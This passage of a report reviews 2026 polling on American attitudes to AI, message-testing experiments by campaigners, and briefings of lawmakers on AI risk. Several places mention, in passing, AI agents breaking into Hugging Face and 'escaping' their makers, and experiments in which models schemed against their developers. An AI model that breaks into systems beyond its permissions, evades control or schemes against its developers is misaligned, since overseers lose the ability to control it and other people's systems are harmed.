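| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% |
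| Gallup, 2026 | Harm and good to society now | 39% | 9% | 52% |

These polls asked different questions but got similar results. About four in ten Americans expect or see mostly harm from AI, and far fewer expect or see mostly good. But the pessimistic group is not a majority in any of the polls.

Pessimism has not grown steadily either. In Gallup's series, the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Annenberg's figure fell by 2.4 points between spring and summer, but the true change could have been anything from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so there may have been no change. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 per cent, which may also reflect no real change. Only opposition to new local data centres clearly rose over those four months,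 from 49 to 61 per cent.

A Quinnipiac University poll in March found a bigger shift, with 55 per cent expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a rise of 11 per cent in eleven months. If that means percentage points, as it probably does, the earlier figure was 44 per cent.

Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the disclosure changed anyone's mind.

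### What people expect AI to damage

Annenberg also asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life, six in summer and seven in spring. People were most pessimistic about personal privacy and data security, where 69 per cent expected a negative impact. Children's safety online came next with 61 per cent, then jobs with 58 per cent and the accuracy of news and information online with 51 per cent. Only 38 per cent expected AI to be bad for household utility costs, and 26 per cent weren't sure. Medical research was the one area where more people expected good than harm. The list had no item on democracy, the concentration of wealth or power, or human extinction, so respondents couldn't record fears about them.

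Americans were even more pessimistic about jobs in Gallup's survey, where 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. But only 41 per cent of the workers Annenberg surveyed in spring were somewhat or very worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI. Gottfried and colleagues similarly found that more people expected AI to be bad for society (40 per cent) than for them personally (31 per cent). In the Fox poll, 79 per cent felt they controlled the technology in their lives rather than the other way round, the same share as almost 30 years ago.

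Many Americans, then, expect AI to affect mainly other people. This could be one reason why concern is common but few people put the issue first, though none of these polls tested that.

### Party

Majorities in both parties want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer round, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans (up from 53 per cent in spring) said the government had done too little.

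Americans' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively depends heavily on who runs the government. In 2024, under President Biden, 54 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans had little or no confidence in it, according to Gottfried and colleagues. By February 2026, under Trump, 74 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans did. Democrats are now keener on regulation than Republicans but less confident in the people who would carry it out. In 2024, the two parties were almost equally likely to doubt that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 65 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans doubted it.

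Annenberg argues that AI is still less partisan than other issues. In spring it asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than he had in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought so. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, while immigration, inflation and the economy had gaps of 75 or 76 points. But it is still a very large gap, and a question that names two presidential candidates will bring out party loyalty on almost anything. In the midterm elections, voters were split over which party would handle AI better, which is better evidence that neither party has a clear advantage on the issue.

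### How wording changes the answers

Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 per cent chose that answer. Without that option, many of them would presumably have picked a side, and most people who did pick one in 2026 chose harm. This may partly explain why some other polls find clear majorities who expect more harm than good.

The largest set of examples comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute polls voters on the regulation of advanced AI, and its choice of title shows which conclusion it wants readers to draw. On 10 and 11 June it surveyed 1,007 likely voters and asked about federal oversight in eight ways.

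Support for mandatory safety and security standards was highest, at 78 per cent, when the alternative was no regulation. It was 65 per cent when the alternative was a voluntary review of the most capable models, and 62 per cent preferred standards led by the government to standards led by companies. When people were simply asked whether they supported a proposal, 71 per cent supported mandatory safety testing before release and 59 per cent supported federal testing for national security.

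The institute concludes that support holds up when the wording changes, and every version got a clear majority. But wording doesn't explain the whole 19-point gap between the highest and lowest results, because the policies also differ. Someone can consistently want safety standards and oppose tests run by national security officials. The 78 per cent result is also partly due to a weak alternative. The standards in that question would stop people using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI evading human control. Only 8 per cent chose the other option, which left responsibility for illegal activity entirely to users.

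The institute ran a cleaner test by pairing a ban on local data centres with two different alternatives. When the alternative was to allow data centres with no rules for AI, 57 per cent chose the ban. The institute then kept the wording of the ban but changed the alternative to data centres with safety, security and transparency rules and some protection for workers. Support for the ban fell by about a third, to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent chose the regulated data centres.

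Three other questions asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. In these, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 per cent that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements put to them, especially when agreeing seems to have no downside. The off-switch statement left out who would operate the switch and what it might cost, so 86 per cent is a poor guide to how many would back an actual bill.

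Supporters and opponents of federal preemption, under which federal law overrides state laws, can each find a majority in the institute's poll of voters. Only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI, half would let states regulate until Congress passes a federal law, and 20 per cent would let states set their own rules without that condition. The institute adds the last two groups together and reports that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority. But a supporter of preemption could add the first two and claim that 66 per cent would let federal law replace state laws sooner or later. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, 15 per cent wanted the states to, and a third weren't sure. The 52 per cent is consistent with the 16 per cent, because the federal government can lead while states still pass their own laws.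 The polls suggest that few people want to bar states from regulating AI while Congress does nothing.

Party differences also depend on wording. The institute calls them negligible, with 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferring mandatory standards to no regulation. The gap was 22 points when Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little. This may be partly because respondents were judging the government's record, which in 2026 was largely Trump's. A Republican could think Trump had done about enough and still prefer mandatory standards to no regulation.

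The surveys conflict on whether young or old people are more worried. In Annenberg's summer round, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, against 30 per cent of those aged 65 or more, and Pew and Gallup also found the youngest adults the most negative. The AI Policy Institute found the reverse among the voters it surveyed, with 41 per cent of those under 35 more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 or more. The voters in Fox's polling fit that pattern better, since those over 65 mostly remained afraid of AI or disliked it, while the under-30s had warmed to it since 2023.

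Sampling may explain some of this. The institute used online panels that people join by choice, which are cheaper but riskier than random samples. It says YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the questions in 2023. But Fox used a random sample and found much the same pattern. Alternatively, young people who vote may be more relaxed about AI than those who don't, or young people may find AI exciting to use and still expect it to turn out badly. The difference matters for anyone hoping to mobilise voters, because only about one in ten voters in the 2026 midterms was under 30.

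### Does concern decide votes?

Two polls from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In an NBC News poll in October, only 3 per cent of voters said that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that a few weeks later, 56 per cent of midterm voters told NBC's exit poll that data centres had been either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 per cent) or a major factor in it (33 per cent).

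Other news organisations published similar findings, but these aren't independent confirmation, because the Associated Press, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox and ABC shared one survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) carries the Associated Press account of it. The margin of sampling error was only 0.6 points, so chance is not a serious problem, but the meaning of the results depends on how people understood the questions.

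The 3 per cent and the 56 per cent don't really conflict, because voters could name only one issue as the most important but could call any number crucial to their vote. Roughly half said government corruption was crucial, roughly half said the cost of living was, and 23 per cent said data centres were, so these three issues alone add up to well over 100 per cent. Suppose a voter in Ohio is angry about food prices most of all, then corruption, then a data centre near her house. She could call all three crucial in the exit poll, but in October she would have named the cost of living, so she would not have been counted among those who put data centres first.

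Both figures are misleading. The 3 per cent leaves out everyone who ranked data centres second or third, and it concerns the country's problems rather than people's votes. The 56 per cent probably overstates how many people the issue moved, because someone who has just heard an issue named may be reluctant to say that it played no part. The "major factor" half of that figure is especially unreliable. The most useful comparison is between answers to the same question, where data centres came well behind corruption and the cost of living. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

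Reason's Christian Britschgi likes data centres but thinks the sceptics have underrated them as a political issue. He says nobody would have named them as the top issue in 2024, so even 3 per cent is a big rise. He also argues that voters dislike them mainly because they may push up electricity prices, so some who are angry about data centres name the cost of living instead. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing. When survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words, only 10 per cent mentioned utility costs, compared with 28 per cent who mentioned the environment, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

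The same survey shows why votes about data centres are a poor measure of worry about AI. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry behind it. Some reports of the exit poll refer to "AI data centers" and others just to "data centers", but either way the item was about buildings. A voter who wanted to protect the local water supply and one who feared that OpenAI was becoming too powerful could both have called the issue crucial. It would be wrong to say that 56 per cent of Americans voted on AI, let alone on AI and power.

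In the exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit (2026). This is well above the four in ten in polls from earlier in the year. Opinion may have hardened after the summer's break-ins and the autumn's warnings from industry leaders. But midterm voters also differ from adults as a whole, and offering an answer such as "equal amounts" can change the results considerably. In any case, the question measures voters' concern about AI rather than how much weight they give the issue.

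Unprompted answers are another measure of salience. In June, Fox asked voters to describe how they felt about AI and sorted the answers into groups. Fourteen per cent called it innovative or helpful, 14 per cent called it a bad idea and 10 per cent were afraid or thought it dangerous. Just 5 per cent mentioned jobs, 3 per cent the potential for abuse and 1 per cent data centres. Fox's published list had no separate group for power or control by companies. The question asked about feelings, so the answers understate how many people worry about particular dangers. Even so, power doesn't seem to be the first thing AI brings to mind for most people, although 71 per cent agree that technology companies are too powerful.

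Yet concern about power in general mattered a lot in the midterms. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue, and roughly three in ten named the state of democracy, far more than named immigration or healthcare. About seven in ten thought Congress was doing too little to check the president. These voters were judging Trump and Congress, and the results don't show how many of them connected their worries with AI. Most of those who put democracy first voted for Democrats. A campaign that tied AI to the state of democracy might therefore reach people who already care about power but lose some of the Republicans who want AI regulated.

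### Missing questions about power grabs

None of the questions reported from these polls is about a power grab. None covers whether people would worry if software replaced the officials and soldiers who might refuse an unlawful order, or if a company trained its AI models to be secretly loyal to the company.

The closest survey questions do not measure whether Americans worry about people using AI to seize power. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84 per cent agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk that Congress should address, but a power grab would need AI that obeys the people attempting it. An off switch, meant to guard against loss of control, could even help a president seize power if he controlled the switch.

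Concern about privacy comes closer to concern about misuse by the powerful. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71 per cent expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and in the Little Tech poll 90 per cent were concerned about how large corporations collect and use their data. But the first question doesn't separate fear of identity thieves from fear of the police, and the second is only about companies. Neither result shows what Americans think of the mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to allow. A pollster could find out by asking separately about criminals, companies and the government, and then asking how much each fear would affect a person's vote.

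## Which messages make people willing to act

Someone can tell a pollster that AI worries them and never sign, donate or call anyone about it. Since late 2024, several teams have run experiments and focus groups to find out which messages move people from concern to action. They have tested messages about jobs, children, extinction and the environment, but hardly ever about power. They also measured different things. Some asked people which of several messages they found most compelling. Others asked how worried people were after reading something, or whether they would sign a petition, and two teams also gave people a real petition to sign.

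### Jobs and children against extinction

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online survey panels. They wrote three messages of about the same length on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored well. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, inequality and mental health scored lower, and existential risk, which covers human extinction, came last.

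These scores come from a method called best-worst choice, or maximum difference scaling. Each person saw four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chose the most compelling and the least compelling. They did this 15 times with different sets of four, so each message came up about three times per person. A simple way to score the answers is to take the percentage of people who chose a message as best and subtract the percentage who chose it as worst. Suppose 100 people all see the same four messages and answer like this (the numbers are invented):

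| Message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Inequality | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

Making people choose between messages has an advantage over asking them to rate each one from one to ten, because many people would give every message an eight. But the scores always add up to zero, so they only show how the messages compare with each other. Jobs could score +30 and extinction −40 whether all four messages would get readers to call Congress or none would get anyone to do anything.

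The method measures which message on the list people prefer. Trippenbach and colleagues present it as a test of which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, but they say respondents picked the message they found most compelling. Their focus groups suggest why the difference matters. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The theme that won the test may therefore be one that people worry about privately.

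An average can also hide the preferences of the people who matter most to a campaign. In the example, half the readers like the extinction message least, but ten like it best. If those ten protested and the 40 who preferred the jobs message did nothing, an organiser would do better to use the extinction message. Seismic, where two of the team work, had looked for unusually active people in an earlier survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. One group, which it called "Tech-Positive Urbanites", uses AI eagerly, worries about its risks and joins protests much more often than the average citizen. That survey came four months before the message test, so it can't show which of the 18 messages would move such people.

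The three messages about children all did about equally well, so that theme's result probably doesn't depend much on the exact wording. The mental health theme scored low largely because of one odd message, in which a speaker called AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can make a whole theme look weak, and this could have happened to inequality or extinction too.

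The team also overstated its result on extinction. The paper's opening summary says existential risk came last in every demographic group, but a later section ranks it fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The data do support the claim that extinction was the least popular of the six themes overall. Two of the four authors work at Seismic, and the others come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, so all four work in campaigning or policy advocacy.

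### What a politician's speech changed

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring action. Between 10 October and 4 November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans. They randomly assigned most respondents to read one of three short statements about automation and AI, attributed to an invented politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs. The pessimistic one warned of worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one combined the two. A control group of 3,304 people read nothing.

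Everyone then answered whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org, with texts that matched the three statements. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign. The statements changed those figures as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
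|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is true of the optimistic and balanced statements, but the paper doesn't show it for the pessimistic one, which is the kind of message a campaign for regulation would use. The optimistic statement mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, as one would expect if it reassured them. With the balanced statement, almost all of the fall was in willingness to sign the optimistic petition, which favoured promoting AI, so it should matter little to campaigners who want AI restrained.

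Still, the result for the pessimistic statement should disappoint campaigners. After reading that AI would destroy jobs, more people wanted politicians to act, but there was no clear sign that more were willing to act themselves. The study could have missed a small effect, because the uncertainty in the other two results suggests that a change in willingness would have had to be about 2.5 points in either direction to be statistically significant.

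"Politicising" is also a strong word for having survey respondents read a few paragraphs from a fictional politician. In real politics, people hear about an issue repeatedly, from leaders they already love or hate. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology or country, but they might have if the statement had come from Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders.

The effect on opinions didn't last either. The team surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again in December 2024 and January 2025, and the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. The American election and other events in between may have made people forget the messages. The paper has not gone through peer review, and its data are two years old, from a time when most Americans had heard much less about AI than they had by the end of 2026.

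### Saying yes and then signing

At the end of the survey, Battiston and colleagues sent a link to the chosen petition to people who had said they would sign it. Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample had said they would sign a petition. About 3 per cent of the sample did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said yes.

The survey's design may explain part of the gap. The researchers wanted to offer the petition link straight after the question, but the polling company would not allow it, so people reached it only after finishing a long questionnaire. They then had to leave the survey and sign in public. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that people would worry less about being identified, but some must have worried anyway. Ticking "yes" in a survey also requires no commitment.

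The gap matters for any test that measures only what people say they would do. Of 1,000 people like those in the survey, 430 would say they will sign the petition and 30 would do so. Suppose a better message persuades another 30 to say yes, which would be a respectable result for this kind of experiment. If they follow through at the same rate, the petition gains two signatures. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 100,000 people in each group, far more than any test of AI messages has used.

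Battiston and colleagues could not match the real signatures to the statements people had read, so their experiment can't show which message led more people to sign. They could only compare the petitions themselves. The balanced one got 52 per cent of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36 per cent and the optimistic one 12 per cent. Among people in the control group who only said they would sign, the three were much closer, and the pessimistic petition was slightly ahead of the balanced one. Those who actually signed seem to have preferred a moderate petition, but they were a small group and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

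The team also worked out that 3 per cent of the American population would come to 6.8 million signatures. That would be a huge petition, but getting it would mean asking every American individually, as the survey asked its respondents, and campaigns normally struggle to get people to look at a petition at all.

Signing is also one of the easiest political actions. None of these tests tracked whether people later called a member of Congress, gave money, went to a meeting or changed their vote. The people who sign after reading one message may not be the same people who would go to a meeting after reading another.

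### The environment and anger in a British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, designed a trial to focus on action. In its proposal on Manifund, a charitable funding website, the lab described a "mobilization gap" between widespread concern about AI and the small number of people who do anything about it. It planned to test messages in both the United States and Britain, but the trial it published in March 2026 covered only British adults, 3,467 in total.

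The researchers randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI, eleven in all, and then measured how willing they were to act. According to a summary by advocates of public campaigning, environmental harm scored highest on the researchers' index, at 100. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

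That is more than eight times the share who signed in the survey by Battiston and colleagues. Britons may be keener on regulating AI, and the topic was much bigger in 2026 than in 2024, but the procedure probably explains a good deal of the difference. People may sign far more readily right after reading about harms, or when they don't have to go to another website. Neither figure is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of the public that would sign.

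Extinction's score of 14 on the index means only that it did far worse than environmental harm, not that 14 per cent of people would act on it. Extinction also came last in the American test, which used a different method, so that result looks fairly solid. Jobs beat every other theme in the American test but did only moderately well in Britain. The American test did not include the environment, so nobody knows whether it would have beaten jobs there too. The American focus groups also suggested that people may find a message about lost jobs compelling but do little about it.

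According to the same summaries, anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act; anxiety and fear did not. People were also more willing to act if they thought the harm was happening now, or if they felt concern for others who would suffer from it. These findings are less certain than the ranking of harms, because the researchers could randomly assign what people read but not how angry they became. Angry people may have been more politically active to begin with.

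The lab had expected anger to matter, and had already called it the most obvious ingredient of a movement in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). That could still be right, and movements from civil rights to climate offer some support for it, but the petitions in the earlier survey don't fit it very well. In the follow-up, Battiston and colleagues asked people how the three petitions made them feel. People associated the balanced petition least with anger and fear, and it was the one with the most real signatures. Perhaps anger gets people to act while a reasonable-sounding text makes it easier to sign, but neither team tested that idea.

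The ranking may not be very stable, either. Part of the British fieldwork took place during the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people had used to make fake nude pictures of others. Anger about child safety surged in open-ended answers during the week the scandal peaked. A trial conducted a month earlier or later might have produced different results.

### Whether to talk about extinction

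The most heated argument about messages concerns extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners who talk to the general public should lead with something else. They cite the difficulty people have in imagining exponential growth, as well as research on how people react to reminders of their own death. Many become defensive, hold on to their existing beliefs and avoid the subject. If so, a message that everyone will die might catch people's attention and then lose it. This explanation, too, comes from studies of other subjects. People liked the extinction messages least in the team's own test, but the test can't show that fear of death was the reason.

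Critics also often complain that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They showed different stories about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, stories of catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, but people still worried more about present problems such as bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Hoes concluded, in a statement from the University of Zurich, that attention to long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

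This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and that fear of extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence about newspapers, which have limited space, or Congress, which has limited time. A legislator who spends a year on a bill about runaway AI may well not have time for one about surveillance, whatever voters think. The experiment also measured worry, so campaigners can't use it to work out which story would get people to act.

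Some evidence suggests that extinction warnings work better when people have time to think. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a public talk and conversation at Harvard University. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent of those who answered agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most. The audience wasn't typical, because everyone had chosen to attend an event about the risk and half already put it at 50 per cent or more beforehand. The organisers didn't measure what anyone did after the event.

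Stories about a particular person may also help. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that stories about an identifiable victim raised concern more than other stories did. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was fictional and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. A future disaster can evidently hold people's attention if they can picture someone it happens to. Extinction is harder to convey this way because it has no single victim, and a story about one poisoned person is mainly about a weapon.

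The British trial supports the same conclusion. According to one of the summaries, reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. An AI policy advocate guesses that people need to understand how a catastrophe would happen before they worry about it. That seems plausible, since most people understand what war is but few can picture how a chatbot would cause human extinction.

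### When a warning became news

Focus groups held over four evenings in July and August 2026 gave a hint of how much a real event can help. Engagious, a firm that specialises in this kind of research, ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show which sentences they like and which put them off.

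In July, the script asked people to worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. After the full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in for the August groups. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the change had a sizeable effect and that future risks no longer seemed like scaremongering.

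The comparison isn't clean because the script for the August groups had other changes too. It included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the poorly received claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, what the scores were or who paid for the research. Focus groups are too small to show what the country thinks, but they are useful for working out why people react as they do. Here the reason is easy to believe, because a break-in has already happened, whereas listeners have to take a chief executive's forecast on trust.

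The July groups also supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch", stronger controls on chip exports and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrust bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

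Engagious also tested an opposing script, which promised better health, more food and a stronger economy. Participants didn't believe much of it. But the firm was looking for a message in favour of safety rules, and an AI company spending heavily on advertising might find better arguments. None of the tests discussed here shows how well a warning persuades people once they have heard a good reply to it.

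The tests suggest that extinction is a poor opening topic for people who haven't thought about AI before, though they don't show that campaigners should never mention it. It seems to work better after a concrete example or with people who have an hour to spare, and it doesn't stop people from worrying about jobs or bias. Whether to use it depends on whether a campaign needs many people to sign something or a much smaller number to volunteer their weekends, and the tests covered only the first kind of campaign.

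### The missing message about power

This research almost entirely leaves out power. Trippenbach and colleagues included no theme on it. The survey statements used by Battiston and colleagues were about jobs and the economy. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with present harms such as bias and disinformation. Social Change Lab's proposal on Manifund listed surveillance, which is close to misuse by the powerful, among the harms it might test, but the summaries of the finished trial include no score for it.

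The one exception is the script from Engagious, which included "humans using AI to gain control over others" in a list of future problems. The firm didn't report reactions to that line separately. The line came between items about people causing catastrophic harm with AI and AI threatening humans by itself, and in August it followed the Hugging Face story. Listeners who had just heard about software escaping its makers may have agreed with the whole list, so their reaction is very weak evidence of whether they feared a president or chief executive using AI to gain control.

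Of the themes scored separately, inequality is the closest to the power of AI companies. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, it did worse than jobs, children and weapons, though it did better with people aged 25 to 34 than with others. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who wants to campaign against the companies' power. A message about a few firms getting rich would probably appeal to many of the same people as one about a few firms getting powerful, since both are about society as a whole rather than someone's own child or job.

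But inequality is about who gets the money rather than who has the power to make decisions. A voter who doesn't mind billionaires might still be furious about a government that records conversations in the street. The inequality score is some evidence of how a message on corporate power would do, but almost none for a message on surveillance or a power grab. Messages about different kinds of power could also appeal to different people. A warning about Big Tech might do well with Republicans who would tune out a warning about Trump, and the reverse could happen with some Democrats. An average across all the messages would hide these differences.

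A message about power could make more people willing to act than the inequality messages do. If anger does lead to action, a power message has the advantage of giving people an obvious target in AI developers. In Trippenbach and colleagues' five-country survey, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. People also described technological change as something that happens to them, which added to their sense of grievance. A message about surveillance has the further advantage that surveillance is already happening.

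An AI-driven power grab looks much harder to mobilise people against, because it lies in the future, has no victim yet, and takes some explaining. Extinction has the same handicaps. A campaigner could instead tell a story about one person, such as an officer who refuses an unlawful order and finds that software has replaced him, though it is unclear whether that would work.

Battiston and colleagues asked about policies that would limit companies' power, including breaking up big technology monopolies and regulating AI and social media more strongly. They grouped these policies together as constraints on big tech. Support for them rose slightly after people read any of the three statements, even the optimistic one, but the evidence for the increase was borderline. Perhaps just thinking about AI for a few minutes makes people a little more willing to limit the companies' power. The effect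 is too weak to base a campaign on, and the researchers conclude that the statements did not raise demand for regulating big tech.

Some professional advice seems to discourage blaming companies. *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, from the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, recommends moving away from narratives "centered on corporate interests and inevitable harms" and towards explaining how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public good. Narratives "centered on corporate interests" could mean either the stories companies tell about themselves or the stories critics tell about corporate greed. The institute's aim is to help people understand AI, and a message that does that well may leave them too calm to protest. The advice against presenting harms as inevitable seems sound for campaigners too, because people who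 think a takeover by AI companies is certain have little reason to try to stop it.

Campaigners have started using the power message without waiting for it to be tested. *Sign if you agree protect people not Big Tech's profits* (2026), a petition posted on Change.org on 25 August, asks people to support a declaration with five principles. The first is keeping humans in charge, and the second is "No Concentration of Power". The others concern human experience, liberty and the accountability of AI companies. Even a very large number of signatures would not show which principle made people sign. The organisers could find out cheaply by showing visitors versions of the page with different principles at the top and comparing how many sign.

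## How lawmakers and officials have been informed

Advocates who meet lawmakers directly have a much smaller audience than a public campaign, which needs a message that works on millions of strangers. Congress has only 535 voting members, and an advocate who gets a meeting can answer questions and ask for something specific. Campaigners have used these meetings mostly to warn about extinction and loss of control. AI companies send far more people to the same offices.

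### What officials knew

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from American counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in 2022 and 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, with the largest rise among Republicans, from 43 to 68 per cent. But 52 per cent of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years.

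The survey covered power more directly than most polls of the public do. Of the officials surveyed, 83 per cent expected AI to increase surveillance by 2050, and 53 per cent expected it to threaten American democracy. Stricter data privacy rules had the support of 80 per cent, and tougher antitrust rules 58 per cent. Local officials were therefore thinking about some of these dangers well before the Pentagon dispute. However, the answers don't show whether they expected the police or companies to carry out the surveillance, or how much they minded it. The figures are also three years old and leave out Congress.

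The evidence on national legislators is mainly anecdotal. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used ChatGPT for small tasks. One staffer told her that it was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Her later article, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an American advocate with similar stories from Washington. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to hear that whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office wanted an explanation of what a data centre is, which few politicians would have needed by the 2026 midterms.

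### How a briefing works

García Martínez works for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began in late 2024, so its staff wrote to parliamentarians repeatedly until they got an answer. Many parliamentarians accepted briefings because they had three to five staff at most, none of whom had time to study AI.

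A briefing takes about 45 minutes. The adviser usually begins with the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and hands over the list of signatories. Seeing Nobel laureates and chief executives on the list makes the listener wonder why they signed, instead of expecting the adviser to prove on the spot that AI could kill everyone. The adviser then explains that developers train models on data instead of programming each behaviour, and so don't fully understand what they have built. Next, the adviser describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before anyone may use them. Polls and newspaper articles help show that voters care.

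At the end of the meeting, the adviser asks the politician to publicly support a four-sentence statement. It repeats that AI scientists and company heads regard preventing extinction from AI as a global priority, adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. García Martínez counts signatures because politicians are polite and rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time, whereas publicly signing a statement about extinction carries at least some political risk.

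Volunteers have adapted the method for Congress. Torres (2026) offers a document to leave with a congressional office and a one-page card for the visitor with a 30-minute plan, replies to common objections and the request to make at the end. The document, *AI Safety Briefing*, puts extinction and loss of control first and notes that there are no federal safety requirements for developing AI. Torres describes the card's tips as lessons from more than 140 congressional briefings, but they seem to come from García Martínez's meetings in Britain. Advice such as accepting an offered coffee applies in either country, but volunteers may find members of Congress less willing to sign than British parliamentarians were, because members may have to worry about an industry super PAC.

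### ControlAI's results

By 5 May 2026, 125 British legislators had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, according to lgonza, who co-wrote an assessment of the campaign. About three full-time advisers had done the work. The two writers rate the campaign as one of the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics, but they acknowledge that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, which also commented on their draft.

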